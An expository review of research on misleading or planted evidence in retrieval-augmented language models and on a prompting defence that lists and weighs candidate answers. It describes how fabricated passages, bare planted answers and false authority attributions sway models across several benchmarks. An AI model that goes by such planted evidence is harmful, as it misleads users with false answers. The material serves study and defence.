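# Listing and weighing candidate answers: a prompting defence against misleading evidence in language models, and its limits

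## Answering from documents that may be wrong

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots and search engines built on such models often answer questions using documents they have just retrieved from the web or a company's files. If one of those documents is false, out of date or planted, the model can give a wrong answer to a question it would have answered correctly without the documents. Misleading evidence is any material that supports a wrong answer, whatever the cause. Listing and weighing candidate answers is a way of wording the model's instructions, or prompt, to reduce the damage one such item does.

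### Retrieval, memory and two ways of asking

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the practice its name, retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and converted each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content. When a question came in, a program called the retriever converted it into a vector as well and picked out the handful of passages whose vectors matched it best. A language model, the generator, then wrote the answer. For each retrieved passage z, the generator assigned a probability to an answer y to the question x, and the system added up these probabilities with a weight for each passage:

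p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The weight p(z | x) measures how well a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true, so a false passage can still get a high weight. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with the standard pipeline, which has no explicit weights and puts every retrieved document into one prompt. How much each document counts then depends on how the model processes that prompt, which is why the prompt's wording could make a difference.

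The generator also has parametric knowledge, the large stock of facts stored in its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It still draws on this knowledge when given documents. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the system that Lewis and colleagues built correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy answers from passages would have scored zero on those questions.

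A direct prompt asks only for the answer, while a chain-of-thought prompt has the model write out intermediate steps first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a large Google model could set a new record on a test of school mathematics problems with just eight worked examples in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later version that replaces the examples with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step", so nobody has to write new ones for each kind of task.

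The difference between the two prompts has since become harder to measure. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 models to show no working, but a third of the time the models answered at length anyway, often including reasoning. For a stricter comparison, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off a few words later. On competition mathematics, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 percentage points from chain-of-thought over its ordinary direct answers, and 16.0 points over the answers cut short. Some flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off. So when an experiment on a recent model finds that the two prompts perform about equally, the model may have reasoned both times.

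### Four kinds of conflict

Outright falsehood seems to be rare near the top of search results. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, ran 458 questions through Google Search and had trained annotators compare the pages that came back. The pages differed in some way that mattered for 297 of the questions, but the annotators put the difference down to misinformation in only 5. (The researchers had picked questions from collections known for conflicts, so these are not the proportions of everyday search.)

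The risk is greater where few people have written about a subject. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reports that Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post ranking himself first in an invented hot-dog-eating championship, and that a day later Google's AI summary listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Chatbots did better with more widely reported falsehoods. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found more errors where dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

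What counts as a good answer depends on where the conflict lies.

When a document contradicts a model's parametric knowledge, the model can err in opposite directions. *HealthContradict* (2025) measures both errors on biomedical questions. A model over-relies on parametric knowledge when it keeps a wrong initial answer despite a correct document, and it is vulnerable to misleading context when it gives up a correct initial answer for an incorrect document. A prompt that simply makes the model rely more on the document, or less, can reduce one error while increasing the other.

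The right policy also depends on the request. Someone who asks what a contract provides wants the contract's terms, however odd they look, while someone who asks when a treaty came into force wants the true date, from whichever source. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested models on tasks that called for the document alone, for parametric knowledge alone, or for both. When the task called for parametric knowledge alone, the model should have ignored the accompanying passage. GPT-5.2 chose the answer in line with its prior knowledge 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradiction was far-fetched. Plausible contradictions thus misled the model more often than far-fetched ones, which is a problem for any defence that relies on false evidence looking odd.

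Telling a model which source to favour does change its answers. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly without documents, then supplied evidence with one assertion edited to support a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 switched to the planted answer on about 20% of the questions when told to treat the documents as the primary source even if they appeared mistaken, and on about 8% when allowed to let its own knowledge override them. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar gap. The 20% partly reflects the model following instructions, so I would not attribute it to gullibility alone. The 8% is more worrying, because the model had already answered those questions correctly and was allowed to keep its answers.

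Two supplied documents may contradict each other. Cattan and colleagues sort such conflicts by cause, and the best response depends on the cause. A model asked how many countries recognise same-sex marriage may find totals of 35, 37 and 38 because the pages date from different times, and it should use the most recent page. A model asked when the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out may find one page with the date of the first episode and another that wrongly gives the date of the last, and it should disregard the second. If the pages report real disagreement among researchers, as on whether fasting helps people with diabetes, the model should describe the dispute and leave it open. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) also includes conflicts between text and knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about how things are related, as well as conflicts between two passages. In *When Evidence Conflicts*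 (2026), a study of six models on biomedical questions, reversing the order of a correct and a contradictory document changed both the answers and the models' confidence in them.

Sometimes the documents differ because the question is ambiguous and has several right answers. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor of the same name in 1956, so a good answer gives both years and says which man each belongs to. The researchers also add a document with the false year 1998, which the model should leave out. They built 500 such questions, with a little over two valid answers each on average, and the best of the existing methods they tried got 32.6% of them fully correct. A method that always picks one answer must fail on these questions, as must one that repeats everything in the documents.

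Every document that bears on the question may be wrong. Setiawan (2026) tested this case in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* by putting a false answer in the one passage that had contained the correct one. For example, where a passage named Tami Lynn as the singer of a song, Setiawan replaced her name with Anne Archer's. The other four passages in the prompt did not contain the answer. Setiawan told three small models to decline whenever the documents lacked enough information. They almost always declined when the answer was simply missing, but they answered 41.6% of the questions that came with an altered passage. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted answer and only 3% were correct. The models had been told to decline when information was missing, and a fluent false passage appears to supply it.

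Declining may not be the only good answer in this last case. Setiawan counted any answer as a failure, even a correct one, because the test was whether models could detect unreliable evidence. *DeclineCraft* (2026), another test of when models decline, also accepts a correct answer from the model's own knowledge. That standard seems better for a user who just wants the fact. Declining can also mean missing a correct answer. On 395 answerable questions that one specially trained model declined, the other systems in the comparison were right 65.7% of the time on average. If a method draws its list of candidate answers only from the documents, and the documents are all wrong, the list will not include the right answer.

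A model is not told in advance which of these situations it faces. When Google's AI summary gave the wrong year, 1987, for the opening of the Bob Marley Museum, The Star found three web pages linked beneath it. One had no opening date, one was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both 1986 and 1987. A newspaper report from the time shows that the museum opened on 11 May 1986. But a careful reader with only the three pages could not be sure whether one of the years was an error or the two years referred to different events.

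### One question, two cities

*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of two sources in conflict. The model is asked in which city the person who said "The sky is no longer the limit" died. It receives two texts and one item from a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a triple of head, relation and tail. The triple here, (Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City), is correct. One text attributes the quotation to Nixon. The other, a 213-word passage about Los Angeles, includes the false claim that Nixon died there.

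This is a cross-source conflict, meaning that two supplied sources disagree about the fact the answer depends on. The model cannot resolve it by discarding all the text, because the triple does not connect Nixon with the quotation. It has to accept one text and reject part of the other. Nixon's death is a well-known event, so the right city may well be in the model's parametric knowledge too, and a correct answer would not by itself prove that the model had weighed the evidence well.

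Zhao and colleagues score each reply as a set of answers. Exact match, or EM, is 1 if the set is the same as the reference set and 0 otherwise. F1 gives part credit. It combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that the model gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reply "New York City" scores 1 on both F1 and EM, and "Los Angeles" scores 0 on both. A reply with both cities has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, while its EM is 0. Published scores are averages over all questions, given as percentages. On questions with one right and one wrong candidate, a model that always gave both would therefore have an F1 of 67% and an EM of 0%. If a method raises F1 but leaves EM unchanged, the model may only have learned to give more than one answer.

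(Some studies, Setiawan's among them, compute F1 over words instead. On that version "New York" scores 0.8 against "New York City", because it has two of the three words and no wrong ones. The two kinds of F1 are not comparable.)

### The defence and what it assumes

The defence makes the model list every answer that the evidence could support and write a short explanation for each, before it judges any of them. Only then does the model compare the explained candidates and choose. Zhao and colleagues call their version XoT and test it on ConflictQA, their collection of questions with conflicting evidence. The case for it rests on four premises, each of which could turn out to be false:

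1. One source tends to decide the answer too early. If the model already gave the triple and the Los Angeles passage a fair hearing, a separate listing step would have little to repair.
2. Listing brings up the right answer. New York City has to be among the candidates, or the model has no correct option to choose.
3. Explaining each candidate makes the comparison fairer. A passage of 213 words offers far more detail than a single triple, and two short explanations are meant to put the cities on a more equal footing.
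4. The model can then tell which candidate is right. The procedure supplies no new facts about Nixon, so the choice still depends on the same evidence and on whatever the model learned in training.

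## How one misleading source comes to decide the answer

The defence assumes that one source tends to settle the answer too early, but a wrong answer alone does not confirm this. Suppose a model answers "Los Angeles" to the question about Nixon. It may have settled on the long passage before giving the triple any weight, or it may have compared the two and wrongly rated the passage as better evidence. Listing both cities could interrupt an early commitment to the passage, but it would probably not correct a mistaken comparison.

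Researchers can tell these cases apart in a few ways. They can swap the order of the sources, since an answer that changes with the order depends on more than the sources' merit. They can ask a model to judge a statement by itself, then check whether its answer agrees with that judgement. They can also cut off a model's written reasoning partway and see which answer it would already give. Much of the evidence consists of accuracy scores, which rarely distinguish between the cases.

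### The construction of ConflictQA

Zhao and colleagues started from two existing collections of questions whose answers come from a knowledge graph. For each question, they searched the graph for chains of triples linking the question's subject to the answer. Three people checked each chain independently, and the researchers kept only those that all three accepted. For the text, they took the opening paragraph of each answer's Wikipedia page. OpenAI's GPT-4o checked that the paragraph supported the triples and added any missing facts.

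GPT-4o also proposed plausible wrong answers, which the researchers substituted for the right ones in the triples. It then wrote false Wikipedia-style passages from the altered triples, so the false triples and false text for each question support the same wrong answer. This let the researchers make either source false while keeping the question and the competing answers fixed.

The 802 single-hop questions each need only one fact, which either the triples or the text can supply. When the two sources conflict on one of these questions, they support different answers. The remaining 430 questions, including the one about Nixon, are multi-hop and need facts from both sources.

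Zhao and colleagues tested twelve models: nine for general use and three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They gave each model every question twice, once with each order of the evidence, and averaged the scores. The prompt already contained a warning: "The provided triples and texts may contain conflicting or inconsistent information."

### What false triples and false text did

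The table gives exact-match scores, in per cent, for six of the twelve models on the single-hop questions.

| Model | No conflict | False triples | False text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 | 7.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 32.7 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3 | 32.1 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4 | 30.3 | 53.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.3 | 33.2 | 40.2 |
| o3-mini | 86.9 | 38.0 | 52.6 |

The best score with false triples was o3-mini's 38.0%, so the warning did not come close to solving the problem. On the multi-hop questions, GPT-5.1's score fell from 58.1% to 33.7% when the triples were misleading and from 82.8% to 55.6% when the text was.

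These drops overstate how often the false source decided the answer, because exact match also gives zero to a reply that contains both answers. The F1 scores allow a rough correction. If every question had one right and one wrong answer, and every reply gave the right one, the wrong one or both, F1 would exceed exact match by two-thirds of the share of replies that gave both. Some questions have several right answers, so the results are estimates. With false triples, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 46.7%, which implies that about 22% of its replies gave both answers and about 46% gave only the wrong one. The same calculation gives 33% and 35% for GPT-4o, and 21% and 71% for Qwen3-8B. The false source therefore decided most of Qwen3-8B's answers, while GPT-4o gave both answers nearly as often as it gave only the wrong one.

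### Short triples and detailed text

The two conflict conditions also show whether a model has a source preference, a tendency to believe one form of evidence whether or not it is true. A model that could recognise the true source would score about equally well in both conditions. A model that always followed the triples would fail almost completely when the triples were false and lose almost nothing when the text was false. Qwen3-8B comes closest to this second pattern, but on the single-hop questions all twelve models' scores fell further with false triples than with false text. The models therefore favoured the shorter source, an average of fewer than two triples, over several hundred words of text.

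Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern for general models on the multi-hop questions, but their exact-match figures support it poorly. False text lowered the scores of ten of the twelve models by more percentage points than false triples did. GPT-4o lost 35.6 points to false text and 21.6 to false triples. These drops are also hard to compare because the two conditions start from different scores. Without a conflict, GPT-4o scored 80.0% when the triples held the answer and 55.4% when the text did, and the other eleven models also scored higher with triples. This may be because copying a name from a triple is easier, especially as the reference answers come from the same graph. The preference for triples is therefore well supported only for questions that either source can answer.

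With false triples, a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, raised exact match for eleven of the twelve models and lowered it slightly for o3-mini. With false text, the prompt still helped GPT-5.1 and the reasoning models, but two small models, Qwen3-8B and Open-Mistral-7B, made more errors than they did without it. The prompt seems to have made these two rely more on the text and less on the triples, which helps when the triples are false and hurts when the text is false. GPT-5.1 improved in both conditions, which such a shift alone could not produce, so some of its gain probably came from better judgement.

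GPT-4o's replies to the Nixon question illustrate the shift. It gave both cities under the direct prompt but only Los Angeles under the chain-of-thought prompt, reasoning that the text was more reliable because of its "detailed context". This looks like a reasoned judgement, though a bad one, since a false passage can easily be detailed. GPT-4o had itself generated the false passages for the benchmark. A model's written reasoning is not always what produced its answer, so the reply is only weak evidence that GPT-4o compared the sources. XoT, the researchers' version of the defence, also helped more reliably against false triples than against false text.

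Models have preferences about publishers as well as formats. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting claims from invented sources. The models favoured governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media, which is a sensible rule of thumb. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. This repetition adds no evidence, so a model that weighed the sources on their merits would have kept its first choice.

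### Which source comes first

Changing the order of the evidence is a better test of early commitment, because it leaves the quality of the evidence unchanged. Zhao and colleagues compared the two orders on the single-hop questions, using the direct prompt. With false triples, Qwen3-8B scored 19.7 points higher on F1 when the correct evidence came first, and Open-Mistral-7B scored 9.8 points higher, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 7.7 points lower. For o3-mini, every gap was under one point on both measures.

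Taking the first source and ignoring the rest cannot explain the errors in general. GPT-5.1's exact match score changed by less than one point when the order of the sources was swapped, but fell by 55 points when the triples were false. Its mistakes seem to reflect a stable preference for triples. That preference could come from a judgement that graphs are reliable or from a habit acquired in training, and swapping the order does not show which.

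Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, found a much larger order effect in a better-controlled experiment. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with a true statement that gives the answer and a false copy that differs only in giving a wrong answer, so neither form nor detail can favour either statement. They tested six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they counted only the questions it answered correctly both with no context and with the true statement alone. The models chose the false statement's answer 3.9% of the time when the true statement came first and 38.1% of the time when the false one did. The effect had the same direction in all six models.

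This is the clearest sign of early commitment in any of these experiments, because the models knew the answer and the two statements differed only in position and in the disputed fact. But both statements came after the question in the prompt, so the first was also nearer the question, and that could be the cause. The models also had to reply with a single letter, with no room to reason. Larger models that reason first might behave more like o3-mini on ConflictQA.

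The position of a false statement within a passage also matters. Zhou and colleagues tested fifteen systems instructed to prioritise the documents. On average, the systems adopted the planted answer on 31.4% of trivia questions when the edited assertion came at the beginning of the text, 30.3% when it came in the middle and 37.0% when it came at the end. For GPT-5.6, position made almost no difference.

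### Following a statement without believing it

A model that picks a source because it judges that source better should at least accept what the source says. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions about Iran, in English and Farsi, each paired with a true but irrelevant hint. One question is which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The hint is that he married a German student in 1931, but his first wife, whom he married in 1914, was Swiss.

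In English, the nine models chose the option that matched the hint 22.7% of the time without the hint and 67.1% with it. Their accuracy fell from 48.3% to 22.8%. The researchers showed the models each hint alone and asked whether it was true, false or uncertain. The models labelled fewer than half of the English hints true. Yet adding a hint changed their answers more often when they had labelled it false (43.6%) or uncertain (50.4%) than when they had labelled it true (37.6%).

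This makes it unlikely that the models followed the hint because they had weighed it and judged it to be good evidence. A less damning explanation is that models doubt hints on subjects they know little about, where they also have no firm answer of their own. Even so, a model that calls a statement false and then answers in line with it has not used that judgement in choosing its answer.

Wang, Chu and colleagues found a similar gap. Some of their misleading statements were true but concerned the wrong year, place or person, such as a state's minimum wage a year after the date in the question. On a sample of 200 questions, the models labelled only 62.4% of these statements as not applicable. Even when a model had labelled the statement correctly and had answered the question correctly without any context, it still chose the misleading answer 20.3% of the time when that statement was the only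 evidence. OLMo-2-13B accounts for much of this, with a rate of 62.3%, against 6.9% to 18.8% for the other five models. The models labelled the statements and answered the questions in separate requests, so they may not have made the same check while answering.

These gaps give some reason to think the defence could work. If a model can spot a problem with a source when asked about it directly, a prompt that makes it assess the source might lead it to use that judgement in its answer. When the models also had the correct statement, the true but inapplicable statements misled them less than 1% of the time, so an explicit alternative helped them a great deal.

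### When the reasoning turns

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, looked for the point at which a model's reasoning turns towards a planted answer. They took 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions and added one sentence after the options. The sentence was either planted evidence (a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong option) or a planted answer (a bare assertion such as "The correct answer is D"). Other conditions used true versions of these sentences or added nothing.

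The bare assertion worked better than the fabricated evidence in all three models:

| Model | Chose the wrong option with no added sentence (%) | With planted evidence (%) | With a planted answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12 | 63 | 73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 43 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 21 | 49 |

An assertion without an argument gives a model nothing to weigh except who made it, and the models did respond to that. Crediting the wrong option to an authority such as a clinical guideline raised GPT-5.4's choice of it by 71 points, while crediting the same kind of claim to the patient raised it by 4 points. The models distinguished between sources by their standing and ignored whether the claim agreed with the medical facts of the case.

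To study the timing, Linzmayer and Elhadad used only the smallest of the three models, a 14-billion-parameter model whose full reasoning they could read and resample. They selected 40 reasoning traces, 20 for each kind of added sentence, that ended in the planted answer without mentioning the added sentence. They cut each trace after every fourth sentence, attached each opening part to a copy of the question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any pull towards the wrong answer therefore had to come from the partial reasoning.

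With planted evidence, at least half of the continuations ended in the wrong answer by a median of 35% of the way through the trace, compared with 72% for a planted answer. The researchers also ran the test in reverse on 40 traces in which the model had resisted the misleading sentence. They left the sentence in the prompt and measured how much of the sound reasoning the model needed before the share of continuations ending in the wrong answer fell to half. This also happened earlier with planted evidence (29%) than with a planted answer (55%).

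The early turn fits the premise that a misleading source can shape the reasoning well before the end. It doesn't show that the turn came too early, because a model that considered the false claim, found it convincing and built on it would produce the same curve. The study also has no matched set of traces from questions without a misleading sentence. If models ordinarily settle on an answer late, as they may, we can learn little about planted answers from the figure of 0.72. The traces are also unusual, because the researchers chose ones that never mentioned the added sentence, while the 14-billion-parameter model mentioned it in most of its reasoning.

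### Evidence that looks credible

Early commitment is a poor explanation for the results in *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Seven models rated 4,800 false claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without fabricated supporting evidence that was refined until it looked credible. The evidence raised the ratings by 93.0% on average. GPT-5's rating of the most subtle claims, for example, rose from 1.94 to 3.91, or from doubt to belief. A single item of evidence raised its ratings by 85.4%.

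Unrefined evidence had far less effect. It even lowered GPT-5's rating of the most subtle claims, from 1.94 to 1.72. So the models did distinguish weak support from strong, and the refined evidence passed their check. It passed a human one as well, since experts found 89.5% of the items credible. The models also received nothing that contradicted the evidence. Some increase in belief is reasonable under those conditions, and the experiment cannot show what the same models would do with a true source beside the false one. It does show that better weighing has a ceiling when a false source gives no sign of being false. (Warnings about the intent behind the evidence brought the ratings down.)

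Reasoning made the model more susceptible to misleading evidence in this test. With the refined evidence in the prompt, Qwen-turbo rated the most subtle claims 4.05 with reasoning switched on and 3.36 with it off, although without evidence it had been slightly more sceptical with reasoning on. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads the model to favour a coherent story over a true one. ConflictQA reports a similar pattern on multi-hop questions with false text, where DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 81.9% to 39.3%, while the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 74.2% to 51.9%. These errors do not come from skipping the comparison, so prompting for more deliberation may not remove them.

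### How much newer models resist

A single misleading source easily sways small models. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on checking factual claims, corrupting up to three of the passages it received. The model was misled in 0.4% of its answers with no corrupted passage, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. The first corrupted passage therefore accounted for about half of the total increase.

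The larger commercial and open models of 2026 are misled less often. When Zhou and colleagues allowed models to override the documents with their own knowledge, seven such systems, among them GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3, gave up a correct trivia answer for the planted one 9.8% of the time on average. Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters did so 24.5% of the time. Four agents trained by trial and reward to answer from search results did so most often, 37.6% of the time on average. Each system's rate is based on a different set of questions, so the ranking is approximate. Still, the gap suggests that training a model to use search results can also make it too ready to accept them.

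Later models have been studied less. Wang, Chu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to screen their questions for errors, but ran the order experiment, which gives the best evidence of early commitment, only on the six smaller models. That evidence is still missing for the strongest models, and the failures measured in their recent predecessors could be due as much to mistaken judgement as to early commitment.

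## Listing candidate answers before judging them

Answer-space expansion means having a model list several candidate answers to a question before it judges any of them. It is a natural remedy if the model tends to settle on one source too early. A prompt that asks for an answer and then for possible alternatives does not count, because the model has already chosen by the time it lists them. The defence assumes that the list will contain the right answer. Results from older systems suggest that listing is a good way to capture the right answer, but that long lists also include many wrong ones.

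### XoT in two stages

Zhao and colleagues designed XoT for questions that come with both triples and text passages. It needs no training and no further evidence.

1. The model lists candidate answers c₁, c₂, …, c_K that the evidence could support. It must not judge whether a candidate is correct, or drop one because other evidence contradicts it. For each candidate, it also writes a short explanation based on the evidence, without saying which source the explanation comes from.
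2. The model takes the question and the K pairs of candidate and explanation, considers where the explanations conflict, and gives its final answer or answers.

Zhao and colleagues set no value for K, so the model decides how long the list should be.

The ban on naming sources presumably hides whether a claim came from a triple or a passage, since models favour one format over the other regardless of whether the claim is true. But omitting the source from an explanation may also remove the date and publisher, which a model needs to choose between an old page and a new one.

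### The Nixon question under three prompts

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o where Nixon died, using each kind of prompt. The correct triple gives New York City and the false passage gives Los Angeles.

| Prompt | GPT-4o's answer | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Los Angeles, New York City | 0.67 | 0 |
| Chain-of-thought | Los Angeles | 0 | 0 |
| XoT | New York City | 1 | 1 |

In the first stage of XoT, GPT-4o listed both cities. In the second, it chose New York City.

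The printed explanations break the method's own rule. The one for New York City begins "The structured triple indicates", and the one for Los Angeles attributes the claim to "the unstructured text". GPT-4o therefore had information about each source's format when it chose. Its preference for triples on single-hop questions could have produced the right answer here. Zhao and colleagues print the second stage's answer without any reasoning, so we can't tell whether it came from this preference or from weighing the explanations.

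In this case, listing changed the choice between the two cities but did not uncover any new candidates, since the direct prompt had already produced both.

### Other ways to get several answers

Self-consistency also produces several answers, but it chooses among them by counting. The model answers the same question N times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the reasoning varies, and the most common answer wins:

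ŷ = the answer y that maximises Σ 1[yᵢ = y]

Here yᵢ is the answer from the i-th attempt, and 1[yᵢ = y] is 1 if that answer equals y and 0 otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a well-known result in which voting over 40 attempts raised a Google model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting can work even when most attempts are wrong, if the wrong answers are scattered. For example, New York City wins if 30% of attempts give it and the rest are spread evenly over seven other cities.

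A false source tends to make the wrong answers agree. If the Los Angeles passage leads 60% of the attempts to answer Los Angeles, that answer wins the vote, and further attempts only make the result more certain. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to voting in *Debate-of-Thoughts*. In their tests on questions with inconsistent documents, voting raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 0.8 points over a single chain of thought and lowered Qwen3-8B's by 1.7 points. Voting can fail without documents too. On 198 hard science questions, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt performance on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and 65.7% for another.

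A model can choose a correct answer from a list even if that answer appears only once. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), which studies systems where one model judges answers written by others, measures the supply of right answers to a question as the share of generated answers that are correct. If one answer in 16 is correct, the share is about 6%. A vote would very probably miss that answer, but a model that judges the candidates on their merits could still pick it.

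Another approach is to ask the model for its K likeliest answers in a single reply. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin and Fokkens (2025) compared this with repeated attempts at matched budgets and found that listing gave more diverse responses of similar quality. But choosing the likeliest answers already involves judging them, so a model misled by the Los Angeles passage may rank New York City too low to make the list. A fixed K also forces the model to invent an alternative when only one answer has any support. In principle, XoT avoids both problems by prompting the model to list whatever answers the evidence could support.

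A third option is to get one answer from each document. *Retriever Portfolios* (2026) describes a similar method, which runs several search programs on a question and produces one answer, with an explanation, from each program's results. A judge model then picks one using only the question, the answers and their explanations. Each set of results contributes an answer, but only one, even if it supports two. Reading sources separately also makes it harder to find an answer that depends on combining them, as in the Nixon example.

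### From recall-then-verify to SuRe

Listing candidate answers first predates today's chatbots. Shao and Huang (2021), in *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework*, built it into a system for questions with several right answers. One of their examples is "When did *You Don't Know Jack* come out?" The answer is 1995 for the first video game, 2010 for the film and 2012 for the Facebook game.

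Shao and Huang started with a problem in the standard design, in which one model reads the ten best passages together and writes out all the answers. On their test questions, the passages contained 3,670 right answers, but the model gave only 1,554. To see whether some answers were crowding out others, they took 179 questions on which the model had given one right answer and missed another. They replaced passages that supported the answer it had given with passages that contained no right answer. On 43.6% of the questions, at least one such swap made the model give a right answer it had missed.

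This is good evidence that support for one answer can suppress another, even when both are true and the missing answer's own evidence has not changed. The 43.6% is a worst case, because the researchers tried removing different sets of passages and counted a question if any set worked. The model was also small and was trained for this task in 2021.

In Shao and Huang's system, a model reads each of 100 passages separately and lists possible answers. The system then gathers up to ten relevant passages for each candidate. A second model uses those passages to estimate the probability that the candidate is right, and the system keeps every candidate above a threshold. Shao and Huang trained both models for these tasks, whereas XoT relies on prompts alone.

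By changing how many irrelevant passages the first model saw in training, they could make its lists longer or shorter:

| Candidates per question | Share of right answers listed (%) | Share of candidates that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 54.4 | 39.6 |
| 7.2 | 65.7 | 22.2 |
| 28.7 | 72.6 | 6.3 |
| 51.2 | 73.5 | 3.8 |

Longer lists brought steadily smaller gains. Going from 29 candidates to 51 added less than one percentage point of right answers. Shao and Huang chose the version with about 29 candidates, which reached an F1 of 52.1% after checking, compared with 48.5% for the best earlier system.

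The checking step was the weak point, rejecting 1,242 of the 3,288 right answers on the lists, or 38%. The researchers examined 25 of the rejected answers and found that the system had gathered straightforward supporting evidence for 76% of them.

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *SURE*, replaced the trained models with prompts. Their method, SuRe, is short for summarized retrieval, and it is the closest forerunner of XoT. It works as follows:

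1. The model reads ten retrieved passages and proposes two candidate answers.
2. For each candidate, it summarises the passages in support of that candidate.
3. It judges whether each summary really supports its candidate, which earns 1 point for yes and 0 for no.
4. It compares the two summaries and says which is more informative. The system asks twice, with the order swapped, to cancel any preference for the first. The preferred summary earns 1 point, or each earns half a point if there is no clear winner.
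5. The candidate with the most points wins. In a tie, the system keeps the one that the model proposed first.

One test question asks who developed the concept of microfinance in 1976. The model proposed Muhammad Yunus and Grameen Bank as candidates. The summary for the bank dated its founding to 1983, so the bank failed the check, leaving Yunus as the answer.

With an early version of ChatGPT, SuRe raised average exact match over four collections of questions by 4.6 points, from 26.6% with the plain prompt to 31.2%. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered it to 20.7%, and two methods that answered from each passage separately and then combined the answers by voting lowered it to 23.6% and 24.1%. GPT-4 gained less from SuRe, 2.9 points on average, and its F1 fell by 4.3 points on one of the four collections.

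Listing seems to account for a good part of SuRe's gain. When Kim and colleagues added the two candidates to a plain prompt as multiple-choice options, exact match rose from 26.8% to 29.8% on a slightly smaller set of questions. The full method, with its summaries and checks, reached 31.2%. It cost about four times as much to run as the plain prompt, but a plain prompt with 50 passages cost even more and scored lower on both collections where the researchers tried it.

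The passages supplied with these questions were ordinary Wikipedia text, much of it irrelevant, with no planted falsehoods. SuRe's results therefore show that listing candidate answers can help a model find an answer among irrelevant text. Passages written to support a wrong answer would be a harder test.

### Reading every passage separately

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA*, used listing on a much larger scale. Their system retrieves 1,000 passages and has a model read the top 200 one at a time. The model extracts every answer that each passage fully or partly supports, and the system then merges the answers into one list.

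To check the list, a model splits the question into smaller ones. If the question is who worked at both the Curtis Institute of Music and the Juilliard School, the smaller questions are whether the candidate is a person, worked at Curtis, and worked at Juilliard. For each factual question, the system looks up one more passage about the candidate. A candidate stays on the list only if it passes every check.

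The table shows the results for an open model of 8 billion parameters on QAMPARI, a collection of questions with many right answers.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passages in one prompt | 26.6 | 37.8 | 28.1 |
| Each passage separately | 10.2 | 69.5 | 16.3 |
| Each passage separately, then checks | 31.4 | 60.2 | 36.3 |

Reading the passages separately nearly doubled the share of right answers found. The 200 passages contained only 72.5% of the right answers, so the model missed very few that it could have found. This strongly supports the premise that listing brings up right answers when the evidence contains them. But about nine in ten candidates were wrong, and without the checks the list would have been worse than the plain prompt's answer.

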